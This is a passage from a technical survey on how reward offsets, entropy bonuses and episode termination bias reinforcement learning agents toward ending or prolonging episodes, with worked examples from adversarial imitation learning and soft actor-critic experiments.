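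Before the learner matches the expert, however, the logit is negative on average. Over the learner's own steps, the average of ρ_E/ρ_π is at most 1, and the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. The average logit is therefore at most log 1 = 0, with equality only if the two sets of frequencies match. Early in training, the frequencies are far apart. *Generative Adversarial Networks* describes the same stage in image generation, where the discriminator can reject samples with high confidence because they look nothing like the real data.

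Suppose an untrained walking robot falls after 10 steps, and the discriminator gives D = 0.1 at every step. The logits sum to −22. If the robot learns to stay up for 20 steps but still moves so unlike the expert that D stays at 0.1, they sum to −44. Falling sooner is then the easiest way to raise the return. Under GAIL's reward, the same progress raises the return from 1.05 to 2.11.

We can see where the penalty comes from by splitting the logit into two parts:

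logit = log(π_E(a | s)/π(a | s)) + log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)),

where π_E is the expert's policy and d(s) is the share of steps that each agent spends in state s. The first part compares actions. The second is the same for every action in a state, so it acts as an offset that varies from state to state, and it is very negative in states that the expert rarely visits. The learner can escape this offset by moving to states that the expert visits more often or by ending the episode. On a small grid, it may soon stumble on the expert's states and find positive rewards there. A robot with many joints may fall thousands of times first. This could explain why Jena and colleagues favour the logit after tests on grids, while Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, reports that it failed on three simulated walking robots.

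Kostrikov and colleagues also observe that AIRL agents often learn to end episodes early for this reason. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) warns of the same problem and so makes every episode last a fixed number of steps.

Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, instead change the offset. They train simulated cars with AIRL, and a car's episode ends if it crashes or leaves the road. The discriminator is usually right, so the average logit is negative and the cars learn to crash quickly. An earlier version of the method added 5 to every reward, which makes a step's reward positive whenever D is above 0.0067. This helps because episodes differ in length, so the added reward changes which behaviour has the highest return. Konstantinidis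 and colleagues say that it encourages survival without changing the optimal behaviour with respect to the discriminator, but that would be true if all episodes had the same length. With their discount of 0.95, an offset of 5 adds 92 to the discounted return of a car that survives all 50 steps and 5 to that of a car that crashes on the first.

They also found that the effect of a fixed offset depends on the discriminator. A stronger discriminator gives lower logits, so the same +5 leaves less incentive to survive. They therefore recalculate the offset in every round so that the average reward equals a chosen target. Higher targets made the cars crash less, but on one dataset, targets above 9 made the cars' positions less realistic. The target therefore acts as a survival bonus that the designer has to tune, although imitation learning was meant to avoid designing rewards by hand.

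### Why matching the expert assumes equal lengths

The usual justification for these formulas is that they minimise a divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are the same. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that AIRL's reward corresponds to the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(ρ_π/ρ_E) over the learner's steps. GAIL's corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and FAIRL's to the forward KL divergence, the average of log(ρ_E/ρ_π) over the expert's steps. Chirra and colleagues list log D with a divergence that has no standard name.

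Divergences compare frequencies, so they depend on the average reward per step, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the total reward per episode. To connect the two, Ghasemipour and colleagues assume that all episodes have the same length T. The expected total is then T times the average, so the same policies maximise both. They give a second proof for episodes that end with the same fixed probability at every step, where the expected total is 1/(1 − γ) times the average for every policy. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) also states that the divergence interpretation requires equal lengths.

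If the learner can influence the length, the expected total is

E[T] × (average reward per step),

and the learner can improve either factor. Consider two policies under AIRL's reward. One lasts 100 steps with a reverse KL divergence of 0.1 from the expert, and the other quits after 2 steps with a divergence of 3. Their expected totals are −10 and −6, so the learner prefers the second policy, although its behaviour is much further from the expert's.

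GAIL's reward has the opposite problem and can favour longer episodes over accurate imitation. With an ideal discriminator, its average per step is at most 0.693, which the learner reaches only by matching the expert exactly. If the expert finishes a task in ten steps, perfect imitation earns a total of 6.93, while a learner that wanders for 100 steps at an average of 0.3 earns 30.

Ho and Ermon avoid this in their theory by working with processes that never end. Their discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ) for every policy. But if a program stops counting at termination, an episode of T steps contributes only 1 − γ^T of that total, which is 9.6% for 10 steps at γ = 0.99. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) identifies a related error in a method that trains agents to reach goals. When failure ends an episode, the method does not account for the missing share and overestimates how well the agent will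 do. The paper corrects both the value estimates and the policy updates.

We can restore the proof by counting steps in the absorbing state as visits, so that the discriminator assigns a reward to them too. AIRL omits these steps, so its discriminator cannot learn a reward for being finished, as Gleave and Toyer point out. *LS-IQ* (2023) makes a similar criticism of an imitation method that does not use a discriminator, because that method sets the value of absorbing states to zero.

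In the three-state example at γ = 0.99, the expert spends 98% of its discounted time in the absorbing state, and the learner that loops once spends 96%. An ideal discriminator therefore gives D = 0.505 in that state, which GAIL's formula turns into a reward of 0.703 per step. With the other rewards recalculated from discounted frequencies, the expert's route has a discounted return of 70.0 and the loop has 69.0. The expert's route has the higher return, even though all the rewards are still zero or positive, because the rewards no longer stop at the goal.

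## Experiments that train agents on a constant reward

In theory, the sign of a reward can shape behaviour even when the reward is the same at every step, whatever the agent does. We can test this by training an agent on a constant reward. The return then depends only on how long the episode lasts, so an agent that becomes good at a task must have learned from the sign of the constant and the rule that ends episodes.

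In adversarial imitation learning, fixing the discriminator's output at D = 0.5 instead of training it gives the agent a constant reward. Each step earns +0.693 under GAIL's formula, −log(1 − D), and −0.693 under log D.

### An untrained discriminator on Hopper

Kostrikov and colleagues ran this control on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward. The task's own reward has three parts, according to *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025): a constant 1 for every step without a fall, the robot's forward speed, and a penalty for large actions. By default, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation, an episode terminates if, for example, the robot's height drops to 0.7 or its torso tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and a time limit truncates it after 1,000 steps.

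With GAIL's formula and D fixed at 0.5, the agent reached a return of around 1,000 on the task's own reward, about a third of the expert's. It had no demonstrations, yet it did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions.

Farrahi and Mahmood note that a Hopper robot that always stands still also earns about 1,000. The result is therefore what we would expect from an agent that learned only to stay upright, although we cannot tell from the return alone whether it stood still or hopped for part of an episode. The rest of the expert's return must come mainly from speed, which a constant reward does not encourage.

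The comparison with behavioural cloning is less impressive than it sounds because Kostrikov and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration, which makes imitation harder. They say behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL when trained on the full recordings. But the control shows that zero is the wrong baseline for an imitation method on Hopper. Papers often rescale returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. On that scale, a method with positive rewards could score about a third without learning anything from the expert.

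### Grid tasks with several ways to finish

Jena and colleagues tested positive and negative constant rewards on five grid tasks. They disabled the action that lets an agent declare itself finished, so an episode could end only through the events in the table or at the time limit. They trained three agents for each condition and recorded 20 episodes from each. The last two columns of the table give the success rates.

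| Task | What ends an episode | What counts as success | Reward −0.693 | Reward +0.693 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal | Reaching the goal | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| DoorKey | Reaching the goal behind a locked door | Reaching the goal | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of four doors | Opening the red door | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door | Opening the red door, then the blue one | 0.00 | 0.00 |
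| DistShift | Reaching the goal or touching lava | Reaching the goal | 0.65 | 0.00 |

The positive constant failed in every environment, as the theory predicts, because success always ends the episode. The negative constant solved Empty perfectly, since reaching the goal is the only way to finish early. It never succeeded in RedBlueDoors, because opening the red door first only delays the end of the episode.

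DoorKey also has just one exit, so an agent that maximised its return would always succeed. The success rate of 0.25 probably reflects the difficulty of finding that exit. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock the door and walk to the goal. Until it does all three by accident, every episode runs to the time limit and earns the same return.

Jena and colleagues explain that in GoToDoor the agent heads for the nearest door to end the episode, and that one door in four is red. They report a matching success rate of 0.25 in the text, citing the learning curves, but 0.38 in the table of final policies, and they do not explain the difference. A rate of 0.38 corresponds to 23 of the 60 recorded episodes. If each episode had a one-in-four chance of success, the probability of 23 or more successes would be only about 1.5%. So either the final agents did slightly better than chance, or one of the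 figures is wrong.

The average of 0.65 in DistShift is also hard to interpret. Two agents that nearly always reached the goal and one that nearly always touched the lava would produce roughly this average, but so would three agents that each reached the goal in some episodes and touched the lava in others.

These runs measure the effect of the reward's sign when the reward carries no other information. They don't show how large the bias is once the agent is also learning a good reward, because differences in reward between actions then affect behaviour too. Under log D, for example, an ordinary step with D = 0.5 gives a reward of −0.693. If a trained discriminator gives the wrong door D = 0.001, opening that door gives −6.9, about the same as ten ordinary steps. The agent would then accept a detour of up to nine extra steps to reach the right door. With a trained discriminator and the same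 formula, success on the four harder tasks rose to between 0.83 and 1.00.

We also cannot measure the discriminator's contribution by subtracting one success rate from the other. In GoToDoor, the reward's negative sign encourages the agent to reach a door, which helps, but also to take the nearest one, although that usually lowers the success rate. A constant-reward run measures only the net effect.

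### Endings that reveal the task

The Hopper result depends on a rule that ends the episode when the robot falls. Someone wrote that rule because falling is bad, so an agent that never receives the task's reward can still learn from it by observing when episodes end.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues describe this problem in Atari games in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They say that a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in some games, such as Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in play to break bricks. Players who survive longer break more bricks.

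Burda and colleagues trained their own agents on curiosity, a reward for reaching situations that the agent's model predicted badly. They measured curiosity by squared prediction error, which is never negative, so with a termination signal it would also have rewarded survival. They therefore hid the signal. Death became an ordinary move back to the start of the game, and the value estimates included rewards that came after it.

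Without the end-of-episode signal, the agents still avoided dying, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which was familiar and offered little that was new. One version collected more game points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. This is better evidence for curiosity than the same result with the signal, because survival bias can't explain it.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) took similar precautions in a study where the agent was meant to learn only from people's judgements. In the robot tasks, events such as falling over brought a penalty, which the agent had to learn, instead of ending the episode. In the Atari games, the study hid lost lives and the ends of episodes from the agent, although the games still restarted. In runs that used a program instead of human judges, a penalty replaced the end of an episode in every game except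 Pong.

The leak can also come from success. In BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with written instructions, an episode ends when the agent solves the task, which gives an imitation learner information it is not supposed to have. Running every episode to the time limit would remove the leak but waste many steps, so *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) instead adds a "Done" action to the end of each demonstration and lets the agent end its own episodes by copying it. This significantly sped up training, because the agent completed more episodes in the same number of steps.

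Farrahi and Mahmood in effect reversed the constant-reward control by keeping Hopper's reward and removing termination. After a fall, the simulator stood the robot back up, but the learning algorithm treated the reset as an ordinary step. The robot learned to dive forward, fall and repeat, because diving is faster than hopping and falling no longer cut off future reward. In most runs its average reward per step was higher than that of an agent trained with termination, but it earned less than 1,000 between falls.

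To fix this, Farrahi and Mahmood removed the constant 1 and added a penalty of 500 for each fall. The agent then did as well as one trained with termination. The constant had been useful only because the agent stopped receiving it after termination. At γ = 0.99, losing a reward of 1 at every later step reduces the discounted return by up to 100, which discourages falling even though the original reward has no explicit penalty for it.

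Hiding the termination signal can also harm learning for reasons unrelated to leaked information. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested this on Catch, a simple game played with a paddle and a ball. A2C, a standard algorithm, scored 0.996 with the signal and 0.0007 without it, although the game restarted as usual in both cases. Adding a synthetic signal every 29 steps brought the score back to 0.992. A signal on a fixed schedule contains no information about how well the agent is playing, so it probably helps the algorithm separate the rewards of one attempt from those of the next. A drop in performance after the signal is hidden therefore doesn't show that the agent had been relying on leaked information.

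*DERAIL* (2020) adapts the three-state example of Kostrikov and colleagues into two diagnostic tasks for imitation learning, both with a time limit. The true reward is +1 at every step in the first task and −1 at every step in the second. An algorithm that always prolongs episodes will do well on the first and badly on the second, and one that always ends them will do the opposite. Testing on only one task could make a biased algorithm look successful.

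### Adding a constant to a useful reward

The experiments above replace the reward with a constant. Adding a constant to an informative reward comes closer to the repair used in control as inference. Zhang (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, did this to show that training can look healthy while the agent gets worse at its real task. The study trained robots with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, in three phases:

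- one million steps with the correct reward;
- between 250,000 and one million steps with 1 subtracted from every reward;
- 500,000 steps with the correct reward again.

The shift was applied only to Hopper. A separate test used Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and disturbed the learning signal in another way. The table gives Hopper's average return over five runs, always measured with the correct reward. The average was 3,193 before the shift.

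| Steps with the shift | Return at the end of the shift | Decrease | Return after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 2,046 | 36% | 2,958 |
| 500,000 | 1,990 | 38% | 2,538 |
| 750,000 | 2,250 | 30% | 2,677 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,862 | 42% | 2,375 |

Zhang writes that the shift "does not flip the sign of the advantage by construction". The advantage of an action is its value minus the average value of the policy's actions in the same state, and PPO makes actions with positive advantages more likely. The statement is true if it means that the experimenter did not reverse any signs directly, as in the Walker2d test. But a shift can still reverse them when the robot can fall. An offset c changes the advantage of action a in state s by

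c(N(s, a) − N(s)),

where N(s, a) is the expected discounted number of steps left after taking the action, and N(s) is its average over the policy's actions. This is zero only if the action leaves as many steps as the average action does. With c = −1, actions that keep the robot upright for longer lose some of their advantage.

On Hopper, subtracting 1 exactly cancels the constant reward for not falling. The agent still has a reason to stay up, since a fall ends its income from forward speed, but the reason is weaker. The following numbers are invented, but they show how much this could matter. Suppose the robot can choose between two gaits, and γ = 0.99:

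| | Safe gait | Risky gait |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for speed, per step | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Chance of falling, per step | 0 | 1 in 500 |
| Discounted return, correct reward | 320 | 309 |
| Discounted return after subtracting 1 | 220 | 225 |
| Expected total over at most 1,000 steps, correct reward | 3,200 | 1,600 |

The shift makes the risky gait slightly better for the agent, and the measured return halves. The theory can therefore easily account for a drop of 30 to 42%. Zhang tracked returns and the size of policy updates, but episode lengths would be more informative, because the robots should have fallen sooner if this explanation is right.

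The shift could also have disturbed learning temporarily. Zhang's version of PPO estimates an action's advantage by adding up prediction errors from that step onward, with each error weighted 0.94 times as much as the one before. When the shift begins, the value estimates have not yet adapted, so every error is 1 lower. This lowers the estimated advantage by up to 16.8 for an action far from the end of an episode, but by only 1 for the last action before a fall. Until the value estimates adapt, actions that lead to a fall therefore look better than they should relative to other actions.

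*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) found another way a shift can affect PPO. Its agent defends a computer network and earns 1 − c when the network is safe and −c when it is compromised, with c between −0.5 and 1.5. At first, the choice of c had a large effect on performance, although the paper treats the optimal policy as the same for every c. The paper traced the effect to a limit on update size, which the standard implementation applies to the policy and the value estimates together. If a shift makes the errors in the value estimates large, correcting them takes up most of the allowed update and the policy hardly changes.

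With separate networks and limits, and some further tuning, the sign of the reward was no longer the main factor in performance. Because the tuning was done at the same time, the experiment does not show how much the separate limits contributed. Zhang also used a standard implementation of PPO with default settings, so a similar problem may have contributed to the drop on Hopper.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) tested reward shifts of ±1, ±3 and ±5 with a different learning algorithm. The agent adjusts a search program's settings while the program runs, and its reward is the progress made minus the computation used. Every positive shift made the search take longer on average over ten training runs. Survival bias would produce this result if a search ends when it finds the solution. But the paper studies shifts as a way to change how much the agent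 explores, and too little exploration could also make the search take longer.

Fixed-length episodes would help separate these explanations. The Farama Foundation documents a setting that keeps a Hopper episode running after a fall, so it always lasts 1,000 steps. Subtracting 1 from every reward would then lower every return by exactly 1,000 and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. If performance still dropped, the learning algorithm would have to be the cause.

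## Experiments on the entropy bonus in episodes that can end

In the previous section, experimenters set or shifted the reward themselves. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which Levine derives from control as inference, adds an entropy bonus that creates an offset without anyone choosing it. The bonus stops when the episode ends because no choices remain. If it averages +0.3 per step, it acts much like a constant reward offset of +0.3, even when every task reward is zero or negative.

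Most experiments on this effect use soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm for continuous actions such as motor settings. One neural network, the critic, estimates the values of actions, and another, the actor, learns to choose actions with high estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a terminal flag d in the critic's training target. The flag is 1 if the step ended the episode and 0 otherwise. In simplified form, the target is

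r + (1 − d) · γ · (Q(s′, a′) − τ log π(a′ | s′)).

The last term, −τ log π, averages to τ times the policy's entropy in the next state. At termination, the factor 1 − d removes this bonus along with all future reward.

Yu and colleagues point out that SAC uses entropy twice. The actor's training favours random choices in the current state, and the critic adds the entropy of later states to its value estimates. Only the second use can make a longer episode look better. They compared SAC with two variants:

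- SACLite removes the bonus from the critic but keeps entropy in the actor's training.
- SACZero keeps the bonus in the critic but subtracts its moving average, so that it is centred on zero.

### A chain that the agent will not finish

The first test used a chain of five nodes. The agent starts at the left end and receives −0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, which gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. Each action is a number between −1 and 1. Actions of 0.8 or more move the agent right, and lower ones move it left.

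A policy that picks these numbers with equal probability has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. At τ = 0.2 the bonus is 0.14, which raises the reward for an ordinary step from −0.05 to +0.09. With the experiment's discount of 0.99, receiving +0.09 forever is worth about 9, whereas entering the last node is worth 0. For this policy, the reward for an ordinary step, including the bonus, becomes positive when τ exceeds 0.05/log 2, or about 0.072.

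Yu and colleagues ran each method with nine random seeds and counted an episode as a success if the agent reached the end within 50 steps. With τ fixed at 0.2, SAC made hardly any progress, and its value estimates kept rising. SACLite and SACZero both learned the task.

They also let SAC tune τ automatically, lowering it when the policy's entropy is above a target and raising it when the entropy is below. SAC then reached a perfect success rate but needed more training than the other two. Its value estimates rose far too high before falling to the right level.

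The comparison with SACZero is the best evidence that the offset caused the failure. SACZero removes only the average bonus, so random behaviour still gets a higher bonus than precise behaviour, but this change was enough for the agent to learn to finish.

As a control, Yu and colleagues made the last node an ordinary state that the agent could stay in, with a reward of 0 per step. All three methods then reached the best possible result, 47 of 50 steps at the last node. This agrees with the theory that a constant offset does not change which policy is best in an endless process. *EVAL* (2025), which maximises the average reward per step, relies on the same fact to make all its rewards negative.

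However, the control used only a tuned τ, so we should compare it with the tuned runs, in which SAC was slow, and not with the fixed runs, in which SAC failed. With τ fixed at 0.2, SAC would probably have failed the control too, for a different reason. To stay at the last node, the agent must keep choosing numbers between 0.8 and 1, which limits its entropy to log 0.2, or −1.61. Compared with acting uniformly at random, staying there reduces the bonus by 0.2 × (0.69 + 1.61) = 0.46 per step and raises the reward by only 0.05.

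### A robot that does the splits

The second test used a simulated two-legged robot that earns a total of 300 for walking to the end of a course. If it falls, the episode ends with a reward of −100. The robot has four motors, each set between −1 and 1, so at the initial τ of 1 the entropy bonus can reach 4 log 2, or about 2.8, per step. The reward for the whole course, spread over the 1,600 steps an episode can last, is only 0.19 per step.

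SAC learned much more slowly than SACZero and performed worse at the end of training. Yu and colleagues examined one SAC agent after 2 million steps and found the robot doing the splits without moving forward. This behaviour had started after about 1 million steps, when most episodes began to reach the time limit. Holding the posture kept the episode going, so the agent collected more entropy bonus. The bonus shrank at about 1.2 million steps, but the agent took a long time to abandon the posture.

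The penalty for falling also gives the robot a reason to stay still. But SACLite and SACZero faced the same penalty and quickly stopped doing so, so the penalty alone does not explain why SAC stayed still for so long. On a harder course with pits and stairs, SACZero did worse than SACLite, so centring the bonus did not remove all its harm.

Yu and colleagues then tested the three methods more widely, with these results among others:

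| Tasks | Can episodes end early? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Ant and Walker2d | Yes | All three methods very close |
| Four robot-arm tasks | No | SAC much worse than SACLite on two |
| Eight tasks from DeepMind's control suite | No | SACLite much better than SAC on three, almost the same on five |
| Six navigation tasks with a safety limit | No | SAC slower on four and struggling on two |

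SAC's disadvantage therefore does not depend only on termination. On Hopper, Ant and Walker2d, staying upright is part of the task, so an incentive to survive may do little harm. For the tasks that cannot end early, Yu and colleagues suggest two other causes. The average bonus changes with τ, so the critic must learn a moving target, and the bonus can reward behaviour unrelated to the task. Centring removes the first problem but not the second. When the arm had to push a box, SACZero did about as well as SACLite, which points to the moving target as the cause. When it had to slide a puck or pick up a box, SACZero did clearly worse than SACLite, which points to the bonus rewarding unrelated behaviour.

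They claim that putting the bonus in the value estimates has a hidden drawback, and that most of the practical benefit comes from the actor's entropy. They do not argue that the maximum-entropy objective is unnecessary. In one robustness test, they added an obstacle to a navigation task after training. SACLite averaged a return of 9.68 and SAC averaged 9.46, so the agent did not need the bonus in its value estimates to cope with the change.

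### When the bonus is negative

Entropy is never negative when the list of actions is finite, but it can be when actions are continuous. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has an entropy of log w, which is negative when w is less than 1. If actions range from 0 to 0.5, even the most random policy has an entropy of −0.69, so at τ = 0.2 the bonus lowers the reward of every step by at least 0.14. Yu and colleagues note that an agent with a negative entropy bonus tends to end the task too early.

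Changing the units alone can change the bias. The same steering policy has an entropy 4.05 higher in degrees than in radians, because one radian is 57.3 degrees and log 57.3 is 4.05. At τ = 0.2, switching to degrees adds 0.81 to the entropy bonus at every step before termination.

Automatic tuning can also change the sign of the entropy bonus during training. People often set the target entropy to minus the number of action dimensions (*Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment*, 2023). For a robot with six joints, each with settings from −1 to 1, the entropy can start near 6 log 2, or 4.2, and the target is −6. If τ stayed at 0.2, the bonus would go from +0.83 to −1.2 per step. In practice τ usually shrinks during training, which weakens the later incentive to end the episode early.

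The same paper points out that SAC's value estimates leave out a constant. Temperature tuning treats the target H_0 as a constraint on the entropy H, which gives a bonus of τ(H − H_0), but the critic uses only τH. The paper focuses on how this affects exploration, but in episodes that can end, the missing −τH_0 also acts as a reward offset. In the six-joint example, restoring it would add 1.2 to the reward at every step, and the average bonus would be zero once the policy met its entropy target.

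### The constant in the action prior

If we keep the uniform action prior that Levine drops, the agent's bonus is −τ times the KL divergence of its policy from the prior. For a uniform prior,

−KL = H − log |A|,

where |A| is the number of actions, or the volume of the action range if actions are continuous. The largest possible entropy is log |A|, so this bonus is never positive.

*Bayesian regularization of empirical MDPs* (2022) gives the general rule that measuring entropy relative to a prior q is equivalent to using ordinary entropy and adding τ log q to each action's reward. For a uniform prior, the added term is the offset of −τ log |A| noted earlier.

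In the chain at τ = 0.2, the offset is −0.14. The table shows the reward plus bonus for an ordinary step under three policies.

| How the agent picks its number | Entropy | Total without the prior | Total with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from −1 to 1 | 0.69 | +0.09 | −0.05 |
| Evenly from 0 to 1 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Evenly from 0.8 to 1 | −1.61 | −0.37 | −0.51 |

With the prior, an ordinary step is worth at most −0.05 under any policy, so the agent has no reason to stay in the chain forever. The prior also makes the bonus independent of units, because changing units alters H and log |A| by the same amount.

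But the prior can create the opposite problem. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, requires an action between 0.8 and 1 at every step, and gives a reward of 8 at the end. Without the prior, the bonuses add up to −6.4, so the total is +1.6. With the prior, they add up to −9.2, so the total is −1.2. If the agent can quit at once with a total near zero, it should finish the task without the prior but quit with it.

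With finitely many actions, the bonus is never negative without the prior and never positive with it, so the same algorithm can have either bias. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) and *Will it Blend?* (2018) both describe the two forms as equivalent up to a constant, which is algebraically correct, but the constant matters when episodes vary in length.

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that have no task reward and maximise only entropy. A dead agent has only one action, "stay", so its entropy is zero. The agents therefore avoid death, which the paper calls a "survival instinct". In a grid of four rooms, for example, an agent low on energy heads almost directly for food. When the entropy bonus is measured against a uniform prior, its highest value is zero in every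 state, alive or dead. The agent then acts at random and has no preference for staying alive.

### Later tests of the bonus

The closest later test of SACLite's design used Atari games, which have a finite set of actions. In *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) removed the entropy bonus from the critic and kept it in the actor. With τ tuned automatically, this greatly improved performance across 20 games with five seeds each. With a fixed τ chosen carefully for each game, the agent could do well with or without the bonus in the critic.

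This supports Yu and colleagues' recommendation, but not necessarily their explanation. Atari games can end early and the bonus is never negative, so survival bias could have contributed. Asad and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the link between the actor's entropy and the critic's. Comparing SAC with and without the critic's bonus cannot show how much each contributed, because removing the bonus removes both the offset and the differences in entropy between states. A centred bonus, as in SACZero, would help separate the effects of the offset from those of the entropy differences.

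*Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2022) warns that simply removing entropy harms exploration. Asad and colleagues' results agree when entropy is removed from both the actor and the critic. On a scale where a random player scores 0 and a human scores 1, their version with entropy only in the actor scored 0.92, and the version with none scored about −0.01. They also prove a bound, proportional to τ, on how far an agent with entropy only in the actor can end up from the best maximum-entropy policy. The proof covers only processes that never end, so it doesn't show how termination affects this distance.

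In another experiment, the critic's bonus helped. Xing, Luk and Oh (2024), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning in Differentiable Multiphysics Simulation*, trained a simulated robot hand to flip a piece of dough. Their full method had a return of 90. Removing entropy from the critic lowered this to 77, and removing it from the actor's objective instead lowered it to 59, so the actor's entropy again mattered more. They had shifted and scaled the entropy to lie roughly between 0 and 1, partly because of Yu and colleagues' concern about moving targets.

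The bonus can also mislead an agent when all episodes have the same length. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, give a two-step example with actions from −1 to 1 and τ = 1. The first action leads to a good or a bad state. In the good state, a tenth of the action range pays +1 and the rest pays −20. In the bad state, every action pays −1. Ignoring the discount, the soft values are

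good state: log(0.2 × exp(1) + 1.8 × exp(−20)) ≈ −0.61

bad state: log(2 × exp(−1)) ≈ −0.31.

The entropy bonus makes the bad state look better because the agent can act freely there. SAC learned to choose the bad state, while PPO, whose values did not include the bonus, chose correctly. Both routes take two steps, so centring the bonus or restoring the prior would not change the preference. Removing the bonus from the critic should change it, because an agent that acts precisely in the good state earns close to +1. Like Yu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that maximum-entropy methods are unsuitable in general.

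When termination means failure, losing the entropy bonus can be useful. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues use entropy to train agents that stay safe when their actions are disturbed in *Viability of Future Actions* (2025). They note that stopping the bonus after failure acts as an extra penalty. With two equally likely actions, τ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, that penalty is about 14, and doubling τ doubles it if the policy stays the same. Their theory assumes a finite set of actions, so the entropy cannot be negative. With continuous actions and a target entropy below zero, stopping the bonus could make failure more attractive.

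## Experiments on correcting the reward after termination

If we know a reward offset, we can remove its bias by continuing to add it in the absorbing state. In adversarial imitation learning we don't know the offset, because the discriminator sets the rewards and keeps changing them. Researchers have therefore tried to learn the absorbing state's reward from the demonstrations.

### How Discriminator-Actor-Critic learns the missing reward

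Kostrikov and colleagues built this correction into an algorithm called Discriminator-Actor-Critic, or DAC. It makes the absorbing state an ordinary part of the data:

1. The program adds one number to the description of every state. The number is 0 in ordinary states. The absorbing state has a 1 there and a 0 everywhere else.
2. When an episode terminates, the program changes the last recorded transition so that it leads to the absorbing state.
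3. It appends one more transition, from the absorbing state to itself.
4. It does the same to the expert's episodes and trains the discriminator on all the transitions.
5. The usual formula turns the discriminator's output in the absorbing state into a reward, r_a.
6. The critic learns the value of the absorbing state from the appended transitions. Its target is r_a + γV(s_a), where s_a is the absorbing state, so V(s_a) approaches r_a/(1 − γ).

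The value of the last real step is then r_T + γr_a/(1 − γ), the corrected return given earlier. If D is 0.5 everywhere, the agent earns the same reward before and after termination under any of the formulas, so every episode has the same return. The untrained discriminator that kept a Hopper robot upright would no longer reward staying upright more than falling.

The program could also skip the repeated updates and insert γr_a/(1 − γ) directly. Kostrikov and colleagues tried this and found it "much less stable". They do not explain why, but the large multiplier is a likely reason. At γ = 0.99, a change of 0.1 in r_a moves the target by 9.9 at once, and r_a changes whenever the discriminator does. With repeated updates, the value takes about 69 full updates to move halfway to its new level.

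Episodes that reach a time limit get no absorbing transition. If the expert always hops until the limit, the absorbing state appears only in the learner's data, and D approaches 0 there. With the logit as the reward, a robot that falls over then receives a large negative reward at every later step. With GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), it receives close to 0 at each of those steps, much as it would without the correction.

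### What the discriminator learns about episode length

Suppose every episode terminates, and the expert and learner take T_expert and T_learner real steps on average. With one appended transition per episode, the absorbing state makes up 1/(T_expert + 1) of the expert's data and 1/(T_learner + 1) of the learner's. An ideal discriminator therefore has the logit

log((T_learner + 1)/(T_expert + 1)).

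If the learner takes 19 steps and the expert takes 9, the logit is log(20/10) = 0.69, which gives the absorbing state a value of about 69 at γ = 0.99. The next table keeps the expert at 9 steps and varies the learner's step count.

| Learner's mean length | Logit in the absorbing state | Value of the absorbing state |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.69 | −69 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.69 | 69 |
| 99 | 2.30 | 230 |

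Finishing is rewarded when the learner's episodes run longer than the demonstrations and penalised when they end sooner. The same comparison of lengths determined the offset when we fitted rewards to complete demonstrations, but here it determines the reward after termination.

The strength of this effect depends on how the program counts absorbing steps. With the endless, discounted visits of Ho and Ermon's theory, the absorbing state accounts for a share γ^T of an episode with T real steps, which is 0.914 for the expert and 0.826 for the learner that takes 19 steps. The absorbing state's logit is then only 0.10, and its value is 10. Appending a single absorbing transition to each episode instead makes the reward for finishing about seven times as large in this example. Both methods give zero when the expert's and learner's episodes have the same length.

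DAC also trains its discriminator on a replay buffer, a store of steps from current and past policies, so T_learner averages over old episodes too. If half the episodes in the buffer took 29 steps and the newer half took 9, the average is still 19. The reward for finishing stays at 0.69 even though the current policy already matches the expert, and this pushes the policy to finish even sooner. Importance weights could correct for the age of the data, but Kostrikov and colleagues left them out and found the algorithm worked well in practice.

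Keeping only every twentieth step of the expert's data, as Kostrikov and colleagues did for their standard robot tasks, can add a further distortion. If both agents take 100 steps and the program appends the absorbing transition after this thinning, the expert's episode contains 5 real steps and 1 absorbing one, while the learner's contains 100 and 1. The logit in the absorbing state is then log(101/6) = 2.8 instead of 0, so that state has a value of 282 even when the learner imitates the expert perfectly.

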